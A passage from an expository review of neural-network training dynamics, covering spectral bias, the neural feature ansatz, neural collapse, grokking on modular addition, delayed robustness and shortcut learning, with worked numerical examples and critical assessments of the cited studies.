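Practical networks break most of these assumptions. They have many layers, their starting weights are not vanishingly small, and their updates are large and noisy. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that real loss curves often show no visible steps. They suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small transitions. This is plausible for data with thousands of components of gradually decreasing strength, but a smooth curve alone can't confirm it. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), establishing saddle-to-saddle learning throughout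 training is an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

### Strength, frequency and statistics

Researchers often summarise such results by saying that networks learn simple things first, but *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature has several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. A network might learn strong components before weak ones, low frequencies before high ones, or simple statistics of the data before complex ones.

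Neural networks tend to learn low frequencies first, which is known as spectral bias. Frequency here means how rapidly the output oscillates as the input changes. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), Nasim Rahaman and colleagues trained a deep network of rectified linear units on a sum of sine waves. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes.

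The opposite happens in a task that Kunin and colleagues solved. The network adds two numbers modulo 20, as on a clock with 20 hours, and each number appears as a shifted copy of one pattern of 20 values. The pattern in their experiment combined waves of frequency 1, 3 and 5 with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. This run doesn't show whether frequency or coefficient set the order, because the strongest wave was also the slowest. But in their theory the order depends only on the coefficients, so swapping those of frequencies 1 and 5 should make the network learn frequency 5 first. The minimum time before the network learns a wave is proportional to the inverse cube of the wave's coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes this time eight times as long if the dormant units are equally large.

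The neural tangent kernel helps to explain the difference. In the lazy regime with squared loss, the network has learned a share $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of a kernel component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ after time $t$, in suitable units, however strong that component is in the target. For rectified linear units with a single number as input, the eigenvalues fall with frequency. If a low-frequency wave has an eigenvalue of 1 and a high-frequency wave has 0.01, the network has learned only 4.5% of the high-frequency wave when it has learned 99% of the low-frequency one. In the clock task, the encoding favours no frequency in advance, and the small starting weights make the order of learning depend on strength. Rahaman and colleagues' finite network was not exactly lazy, so the kernel explains its behaviour only approximately.

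The simplest statistic of a class of images is its average. The covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, come next, followed by relations among three or more pixels. In their 2023 paper *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt tested whether networks use these statistics in this order. They made artificial copies of CIFAR-10, including one that kept only the average of each class and another that kept only the averages and covariances. At first, networks trained on the copies did as well on real test images as a network trained on the real data. The network trained on averages alone fell behind first, and the network trained on averages and covariances fell behind later.

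In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Nora Belrose and colleagues took networks trained on real images and tested them on synthetic images that matched only the real images' simpler statistics. The networks classified the synthetic images well early in training but lost this ability later. Language models progressed similarly, learning the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises an earlier, consistent finding by Kalimeris and colleagues that a linear classifier can account for most of a network's early improvement.

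The stronger of two signals can also be the statistically more complex one. Suppose two classes differ slightly in their averages and strongly in their covariances. If a unit's activation function is smooth and has a quadratic term near zero, the difference in averages contributes to the utility in proportion to the square of the unit's size, and the difference in covariances in proportion to the cube. For dormant units of size 0.001, Kunin and colleagues' growth law implies that the covariance signal would have to be nearly 100 times as strong to be learned first. With rectified linear units, both contributions grow with the square, so the stronger signal can be learned first.

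Measures of simplicity based on frequency and on statistics can also give different results. A label that depends on whether $|x|$ exceeds 1 varies slowly with $x$, but if the inputs are symmetric around zero, both classes have the same average, so the average can't distinguish them. A claim that a network learned the "simple" feature first, as is often made about shortcuts, therefore needs to specify the measure of simplicity.

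### A rule for the first layer

These results concern when features form. The neural feature ansatz, which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Parthe Pandit and Mikhail Belkin proposed, concerns which features end up in the weights. It starts from the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ of the output with respect to the input, which lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input value. The average outer product of these gradients is

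$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

and the ansatz states that after training, the first-layer weights satisfy $W^\top W \propto G$. The same relation applies to later layers if the gradient is taken with respect to each layer's input. In the earlier task with two angles, for example, the correct answer ignores the cosines, so their entries in $G$ should be close to zero and the first layer should give them almost no weight. Simon and colleagues list the ansatz among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

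Radhakrishnan and his co-authors turned this rule into a learning method without a neural network, the recursive feature machine. It uses a kernel that measures distance through a matrix $M$:

$$k_M(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')}\right)$$

where $L$ is a length scale. The method starts with $M$ equal to the identity, so all inputs count equally. It fits the training data by kernel regression, calculates $G$ for the fitted function, sets $M = G$, and repeats the procedure a few times. If the fitted function responds four times as strongly to the first input as to the second, $G$ has entries of 16 and 1 for them, and differences in the first input then count four times as much in the distance.

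Recursive feature machines had a higher average accuracy on 121 tabular datasets than the neural networks and tree-based methods tested. On photographs of faces, they picked out regions similar to those that trained networks used. A later study by Neil Mallinar and colleagues found that recursive feature machines also show grokking, the delayed generalisation covered in the next section. These results show that the rule is enough to produce useful features, but not that gradient descent follows it in every network.

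The rule is inexact even in the linear network with strengths 4 and 1. After training, each component has $a = b = \sqrt{s}$, so $W_1^\top W_1$ has eigenvalues of 4 and 1. The gradients contain the products $ab$, so $G$, summed over the outputs, has eigenvalues of 16 and 1. Therefore $W_1^\top W_1$ matches the square root of $G$ instead of $G$ itself. In the lazy regime, no power of $G$ matches, because $W_1^\top W_1$ stays close to its random initial value.

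### How the spectrum changes

The spectrum of a representation is the list of its variances along its main directions, from largest to smallest. In many networks, the variance along direction $k$ falls roughly as $k^{-p}$, and a larger $p$ means fewer directions dominate. In *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, Nakamuta and Teramae (2026) worked out how $p$ changes in a very wide two-layer linear network. They assumed that the input variances fall as $k^{-\alpha}$ and that the squared strengths of the target fall as $k^{-\beta}$ along the same directions.

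At the start of training, the representation has the same exponent as the input, $\alpha$. In the rich regime, the exponent then rises towards $3\alpha+\beta$ and later falls to either $\alpha+\beta/2$ or $\alpha+\beta$. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, it goes from 1 towards 4 and back to 1.5 or 2. An exponent of 1 gives the tenth direction a tenth of the first one's variance, and an exponent of 4 gives it a ten-thousandth. The spectrum steepens because the network learns the leading directions first, as in the timing example, and it flattens again as the network learns the others. In the lazy regime, the exponent hardly changes.

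The two endpoints also help explain why the feature ansatz sometimes needs a square root. When both layers learn, the exponent ends at $\alpha+\beta/2$ and $W_1^\top W_1$ matches the square root of $G$. When the output weights start much larger, mainly the first layer learns, the exponent ends at $\alpha+\beta$, and $W_1^\top W_1$ is proportional to $G$. Nakamuta and Teramae saw similar changes in simulated nonlinear networks, but they used the same type of artificial data, in which input and target share their directions.

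### After training accuracy levels off

In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho gave the name neural collapse to what happens in the last hidden layer when training continues after a classifier has fitted every example. The layer's activations for training images of the same class move towards a single point, their class average. Measured from their common centre, the class averages become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 this is $-1/9$, which gives an angle of about 96 degrees. The output weights line up with the class averages, so the network in effect assigns an image to the class with the nearest average.

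This pattern applies most clearly to training data with equally large classes. It doesn't show that the features generalise, because if a network can place each training image anywhere in its last layer, the same arrangement minimises the loss with weight decay for any labels, even random ones.

Classes may not move apart steadily during training. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (Corti, Pacelli and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which two classes first separated in the hidden layer, then moved closer while the network learned the hardest examples. The paper's theory of a network with one hidden layer has a similar peak in the distance between class averages, and this peak nearly vanishes when the labels are random. The peak occurs as the temperature varies, which controls how closely the network must fit the data, so the theory does not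 directly describe changes over training time.

Earlier layers can also keep changing. Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025), in *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, trained a convolutional network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 150 and 300, when loss and accuracy seemed stable, the weights moved by about 7% of their total length. To test whether this affected the features, they joined the early layers from one epoch to the later layers from another. Early layers from epoch 150 onwards gave over 98% training accuracy with the later layers from epoch 300. With the later layers from epoch 1,000, accuracy was lower when the early layers came from older epochs, going back towards epoch 300. The features had therefore changed enough that the later layers worked less well with the old ones.

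Ruan and colleagues suggest that this drift helps generalisation because the later layers see slightly different versions of each image's features, much as they would if the training images were artificially varied. In support, they found that mixed networks agreed much less with the original on test images when 40% of the training labels were random. But random labels damage a network in many other ways, so this comparison does not show that the drift itself improves test accuracy.

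## Generalisation that arrives long after memorisation

In ResNet-20, features kept changing late in training with no visible effect on loss or accuracy. On some small tasks, by contrast, test accuracy rises to nearly 100% late in training, often thousands of steps after the network starts getting every training example right. Before that rise, the network does little better than guessing on new examples. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in 2022 and called it grokking.

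Double descent can also occur over training time, with the test error falling, rising and then falling again. In grokking, the test error usually starts high and stays high until the late drop. The two phenomena may still be related. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) cites a proposal that both arise because networks learn different patterns at different speeds.

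A jump in accuracy can also be an artefact of how accuracy is scored. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.9 on every test question. Accuracy stays at zero until the right answer becomes the most probable one, then jumps to 100%, even though the loss falls throughout. In grokking, the test loss also drops late, so scoring can't be the whole explanation.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

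The best-understood case is addition modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, with strong weight decay. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network quickly fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

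Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The first layer turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of two angles, $\phi = w_k a$ and $\psi = w_k b$. The middle layers combine these to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(\phi+\psi) = \cos\phi\,\cos\psi - \sin\phi\,\sin\psi$$
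$$\sin(\phi+\psi) = \sin\phi\,\cos\psi + \cos\phi\,\sin\psi$$

The last layer uses a similar identity to give every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 when $c$ is correct.

One frequency would not separate the correct answer well from the wrong ones. For 100 + 50 the correct answer is 37, which scores 1 at frequency 14, but the wrong answers 29 and 45 score 0.998. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6, because the waves peak together only at the correct answer.

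Editing the network confirmed this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The last hidden layer passes the waves to the output along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism.

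### Gradual progress behind the jump

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure the wave circuit separately from memorisation throughout training. The restricted loss is computed with only these frequencies kept in the outputs, so it is low if the wave circuit gives the right answers by itself. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with these frequencies removed, so it is low if the network has memorised those pairs.

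| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The network therefore spent thousands of epochs building the rule before its test loss changed. As a rough illustration, suppose that on a new pair the wave circuit adds 6 points to the right answer's score and the memorised part adds 10 to a wrong answer's score. The network answers incorrectly until weight decay has cut the memorised part's contribution to 5. It then answers correctly, although the wave circuit is no stronger than before.

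Calculating these measures requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so they can show the progress only after training. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### Three explanations

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay as a late move from the lazy to the rich regime. They trained a two-layer network on a target that is the square of one weighted sum of $D$ inputs. The network's initial kernel needs a number of examples proportional to $D^2$ to learn this target, while a network that learns features needs a number proportional to $D$. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constant factors. Between these two dataset sizes, a network that starts in the lazy regime can fit the training data but can't generalise until its features align with the weights in the target's sum.

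If this is right, lazier training should lengthen the delay, and it did. A larger output scale made the test loss fall later, and a small enough scale removed the delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) mathematically analyses the same two stages, fast convergence to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift to the rich one.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay drives the switch from memorising to generalising. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. Memorising each additional example requires larger weights, but a rule that already covers the example does not. Suppose the rule has a weight penalty of 40 and memorising adds 0.02 per example. The penalties are equal at 2,000 training examples, and with more examples weight decay favours the rule. Grokking also requires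 the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorises.

According to the third explanation, the generalising solution wins because it takes up more volume among the weights that fit. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived the local learning coefficient for two-layer networks whose units square their inputs. For addition modulo $p$ with $K$ active hidden units, a typical solution has

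$$\lambda = \frac{K(3p-1)}{2}$$

unless the network is extremely wide. At $p = 113$ each extra unit adds 169 to $\lambda$, so a solution that needs fewer units has a huge advantage in volume. In their experiments, estimates of $\lambda$ made from training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation. That is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that volume caused the change. The theory also ranks the solutions without predicting when training moves between them, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge.

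### What happens when the dataset is cut

According to the efficiency account, a network that has grokked should lose its ability to generalise if training continues on fewer examples than the break-even size. Below that size, weight decay should favour memorising.

Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset until they generalised perfectly, then continued training them on subsets of various sizes. Below a threshold subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, although the network had seen no new or contradictory examples. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the threshold, also as predicted, because it scales the penalty on both circuits equally. The move from lazy to rich training does not by itself predict this collapse, since the learned features still fit every remaining example.

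They also tested directly how large the weights had to be. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same outputs, while networks that relied on the wave circuit did not. Near the dataset size at which the two circuits need equally large weights, the theory allowed both to contribute to the outputs but did not require it. At least 6 of 200 runs did settle at partial test accuracy, one of them at 83%.

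### Weight decay and rounding errors

The efficiency account depends on weight decay, and the evidence on whether grokking needs weight decay looks contradictory. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers to add and multiply modulo 97 at the same time. Addition generalised after about 13,300 steps with a weight decay of 1.0, 28,500 with 0.3 and 98,000 with 0.1. It did not generalise without weight decay in runs of up to 250,000 steps. Each setting had only three runs, but Nanda and colleagues also saw no grokking without some regularisation.

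Kumar and colleagues, however, saw grokking without weight decay in a modular arithmetic task, and the total size of the weights rose during training. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a network trained with squared error grokked at the same step with and without weight decay.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) offers a possible reason for the difference. With the usual loss, a classifier's outputs keep growing after it has fitted the training set. The softmax computes the probability of the correct class by dividing the exponential of that class's output by the sum of the exponentials of all the outputs. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a positive number below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the correct output leads every other by about 17, the computed probability can therefore be exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0.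 The correct output then stops contributing to the gradient, and learning can stall before the network generalises.

When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked on three standard tasks without regularisation. Weight decay may therefore be necessary in some experiments partly because it keeps the outputs small enough to compute with. Squared error doesn't keep falling as outputs grow, which would fit the results of Kumar and colleagues. Varma and colleagues had conceded that their account didn't fully explain grokking without regularisation, and suggested that gradient descent's implicit bias also favours efficient circuits but acts more slowly.

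Weight decay may also supply the signal from which features form. Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), which Cullen and colleagues summarise, divides training into stages. In the first, the output layer fits the labels by ridge regression while the hidden layer stays almost random. The ridge penalty leaves a small error, which passes back to the hidden layer. The signal that reaches the hidden layer is mostly noise at first, but it later develops a part aligned with the task, which pushes the hidden weights in a consistent direction. This account combines a lazy start with a role for weight decay, so the explanations can be compatible.

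The lazy start is less certain in transformers. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found that features changed throughout training on modular addition. They also showed that the output scale does not reliably control laziness with the usual classification loss and an adaptive optimiser. A larger scale slowed grokking when they divided the learning rate by the square of the scale, but a smaller scale slowed it when they kept the learning rate fixed. This weakens Kumar and colleagues' evidence from transformers, but not their results with squared error and plain gradient descent.

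The placement of layer normalisation, which rescales values to a standard mean and spread, also affects grokking. Singh and colleagues tried different positions and found that it sped up grokking the most when placed before the fully connected layers. When they applied it only to the inputs that determine where attention goes, the network did not generalise within 10,000 epochs.

### Beyond small tasks

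Researchers have produced grokking on image datasets by making the starting weights unusually large. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) accordingly treats grokking as a special case of poor initialisation, and smaller starting weights or larger targets can remove the delay. If so, a long delay is partly caused by the training setup and need not appear in ordinary practice.

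Language-model pretraining also differs from these tasks in that the model passes over its text about once. Kumar and colleagues note that with unlimited data the training and test losses fall together, which leaves no gap for grokking to close. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) still looked for grokking in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion parameters, but they had to change the definition. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low, even if the model had not yet trained on it. They measured generalisation by benchmark scores after a short fine-tuning.

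The researchers found no single jump across the model. They grouped the benchmark questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct. In each group they plotted, scores jumped some time after the loss on matching training text had levelled off. But any group chosen this way will show a jump at that time, even if the overall score rises smoothly. The study is better evidence that abilities can improve after the loss on some text has levelled off than it is that large models grok.

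Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect smoother learning curves in realistic settings. Modular addition has one efficient circuit that is learned slowly and one inefficient circuit that is learned quickly, with none in between. Language requires many circuits that vary widely in learning speed and efficiency, so their transitions would overlap.

### Robustness that arrives late

A network may keep improving on other inputs after its test accuracy has levelled off. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, measured networks' accuracy under adversarial attack throughout training. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, this accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost equalled ordinary test accuracy by 200,000 steps. They call this effect delayed robustness and also saw it in several other image classifiers and a small language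 model.

Humayun and colleagues explain delayed generalisation in terms of the boundaries at which hidden units switch on or off. Between these boundaries, a network of rectified linear units is exactly linear. They counted how many boundaries cut through a small neighbourhood of each data point. The count fell, rose and then fell again during training. During the last fall, the boundaries moved away from the data and gathered near the border between classes, so small changes to an image crossed fewer of them.

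"Always" in the title is too strong, because the same paper reports that grokking does not happen with batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each unit's values across a batch. The ResNet18 was trained without it. The attack may also miss harmful changes, because it follows the gradient of the loss, which can become too small to follow in a very confident network.

Later work partly answers this. *GrokAlign* (2025), which shares authors with the original paper, found delayed robustness to random noise in a small two-layer network. A separate group, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack again rose after ordinary accuracy had levelled off.

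Fahradyan and colleagues link the change to a few activations that grow far larger than the rest and push the data away from the boundaries. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, setting the four largest activations to zero reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations left it at 57%. But zeroing the largest also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so part of the effect may be general damage. In Pythia 160M, a language model trained on a much larger and more varied body of text, attacks changed about 93% of predictions even with every activation intact, so any robustness it gained during training was slight.

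## Why networks prefer simple shortcut features

The networks that grokked modular addition could either memorise their training data or learn a rule that worked on every new pair of numbers. With photographs and text, several rules usually fit the training data, and some of them, such as recognising airplanes by the blue sky, fail when conditions change.

### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not in some of the conditions where people intend to use the network. A core feature predicts it in all of those conditions. So whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the intended use.

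Suppose a farm puts a green sticker on every crate of ripe fruit, and a network learns to sort crates by the sticker. The sticker doesn't make the fruit ripe, but if the network sorts only this farm's crates and the farm never changes its stickers, the sticker is a core feature and relying on it causes no errors. It becomes a shortcut when a second farm with different stickers starts using the network.

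A feature can be a shortcut even when it shows a real cause. Ice makes roads slippery, so a network that predicts slippery roads from photographs should use visible ice. But if every icy road in the training set is clear of snow, the network may learn to treat roads without visible ice as safe, and it will then misclassify roads where fresh snow covers the ice. Visible ice is a shortcut relative to those snow-covered roads. The network should keep using it but also learn other signs of slippery roads.

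*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) instead defines a spurious feature as one that predicts the training labels but is irrelevant to the true rule. By this definition, the sticker is spurious wherever the network is used. None of these definitions requires a shortcut to be simple, so the claim that networks prefer simple shortcuts needs evidence.

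### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. To vary them independently, they generated inputs with 100 values from one shortcut value $z_s$ and one core value $z_c$:

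$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature appears in the input. A feature's predictivity is how often its sign matches the label. Changing $\alpha_s$ or $\alpha_c$ adds no information about the label, so the best possible classifier would be unaffected. Hermann and colleagues defined shortcut bias as how much more a network relies on the shortcut than this ideal classifier does.

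When the core feature and the shortcut each matched the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the stronger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature, they were biased towards it even though it matched the label only 85% of the time. The bias grew with depth. Linear models had almost none, but a single hidden layer of rectified linear or tanh units was enough to produce it.

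Hermann and colleagues derived which of two features has more influence in very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime. With rectified linear units, it is the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the feature's strength and $\mu$ is the distance of its class averages from zero. Suppose the core feature has strength 1 and is right 90% of the time, so $\mu$ and the product are both 1.28. A shortcut of strength 2 that is right 84% of the time has $\mu = 1$ and a product of 2, so it has more influence. If the shortcut were right only 69% of the time, its product would be 1 and the core feature would have more influence. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size, because the two influences first differ in the ninth derivative of the measure used. It also approximates the kernel and assumes little variation within each class.

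In images, larger features can be more available. When ResNet-18 classified images by the colours of a circle and a square, it relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds whose background pointed to the wrong class.

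On real data, researchers have to measure a feature's availability instead of setting it, and the feature's correlation with the true label can affect the measurement. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with this correlation. The measure also missed a second shortcut that the network learned more slowly than the true label.

### Texture and shape

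*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known example of networks relying on one visual feature more than another. The study used 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

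Local texture is enough to classify much of ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. When trained on these images, the same kind of patch network reached only 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. This training also raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers in the conflict test from 22% to 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to rely on shape, but on ordinary ImageNet it can often classify images by texture alone.

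Researchers still dispute how general the texture bias is. All four networks date from 2012 to 2015, the percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks. The texture also covered the background, so the images contained more texture than shape. Hermann and colleagues report that in later work by Tartaglini and colleagues, networks classified more by shape as the background texture was faded. The original experiment supports the narrower claim that these networks usually followed texture when it filled the image, and that different training data could reverse this.

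### Gradient starvation

Availability helps to explain which feature a network learns first, but not why it might then fail to learn the others. One reason lies in the loss. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the logistic loss on an example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the network's output times the label. A positive margin means a correct answer. The example's influence on the next training step is proportional to

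$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At a margin of 0, this weight is 0.50. Once a shortcut has raised the example's margin to 3, the weight is about 0.047, so the network learns the core feature from that example about ten times more slowly. The example still contains the core feature, but the network already classifies it correctly, with little remaining error.

Examples that contradict the shortcut keep their influence on training. Suppose that 95 of 100 examples agree with the shortcut and have margins of 3, while the other five have margins of $-3$ and weights of 0.95 each. The 95 examples have a combined weight of 4.5 and the five exceptions 4.8, so the exceptions supply about half of the remaining signal for the core feature. The total weight has fallen to 9.3, from 50 before the network learned the shortcut. An overparameterised network can also memorise the five exceptions, which would remove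 most of their signal too.

Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), where they say one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with the logistic loss and weight decay for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. The proof covers only the lazy regime, and its features are directions defined by the neural tangent kernel. These directions need not correspond to properties such as colour or shape.

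A thought experiment about a chess book illustrates the problem. The book marks every best move with a red arrow, so a network can fit the whole book by following the arrows. Learning to follow them does no harm in itself, but the network then makes so few errors that training does little to teach it chess.

If confidence based on the shortcut causes the starvation, limiting that confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared output $f$:

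$$\ln\left(1+e^{-yf}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}f^2$$

Each example now has a finite best output, and in the lazy regime that output no longer depends on the strengths of the features. If a shortcut makes the output too large on some examples and too small or wrong on others, other features can correct the remaining errors.

One test of spectral decoupling used coloured handwritten digits, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training examples but in only 10% of the test examples. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. On images with the digits removed and only the colour left, the ordinary and decoupled networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. But the decoupled network's predictions from colour were much less confident, which allowed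 the digit's shape to outweigh the colour when both were present.

In a second test, networks had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, only 0.85% of which showed blond men. Accuracy on the group where the network did worst rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

Both results fit the starvation account, but the tests favoured the method. The researchers used the test conditions to choose its settings for the digit task, and they used a variant with four adjustable settings for the hair task. A penalty on large outputs might also help for other reasons, so the improvements don't prove that starvation caused the original failures.

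### Ignoring a more predictive feature

Starvation makes networks learn a second feature more slowly, and in some experiments they appear not to learn it at all. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature alone. In their synthetic data, a simple feature needed one threshold, while a complex one needed several because it alternated between the classes in five or seven bands.

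To find out which features a trained network used, researchers shuffled the values of some features across examples and left the others unchanged. When every feature predicted the label perfectly, shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features had almost no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one.

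The same happened with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each seven-band feature allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on ordinary test data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which suggests that they memorised most of the training examples the simple feature got wrong instead of learning the better rule. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not change this.

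The difference between features is unusually clear in these datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of their result, but for a network with one hidden layer after a fixed number of training steps, so the proof does not rule out that the network would learn to use the complex feature with longer training.

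### A theorem about one shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow the competition between a shortcut and a core feature over a longer period of training. Inputs have $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, which is $+1$ exactly when they differ. Neither coordinate predicts the label by itself. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples. The remaining coordinates are noise.

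The network has two layers of weights and rectified linear units, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers on the logistic loss with new examples at every step. Without the shortcut, this network learns XOR in a number of steps proportional to $\log d$ divided by the learning rate. Under the theorem's conditions on the network's size and starting weights, a network trained for about that long with the shortcut present correctly classifies nearly all examples that agree with the shortcut, but its accuracy on the exceptions approaches zero as $d$ grows.

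Early in training, the weights for both features grow roughly exponentially, but the shortcut also gets a steady push that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ (about 100 for 10,000 coordinates). Later, the shortcut gives most examples large positive margins, and the signal for XOR shrinks exponentially as those margins grow. Pezeshki and colleagues' proof of this effect, called gradient starvation, required the lazy regime, but here the network learns features.

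The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the share of exceptions has to vanish as the inputs grow. It also covers a limited training time and does not show that the network would never learn XOR. If the share of exceptions stays constant, the shortcut weights stop growing once the margin reaches about $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a simplified model of one hidden unit that starts from this point. In it, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

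$$2\,\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

and eventually overtakes the shortcut weight. The table assumes that the XOR weight starts at 0.01 and gives the time in units of one over the learning rate.

| Share of exceptions | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Time until it overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
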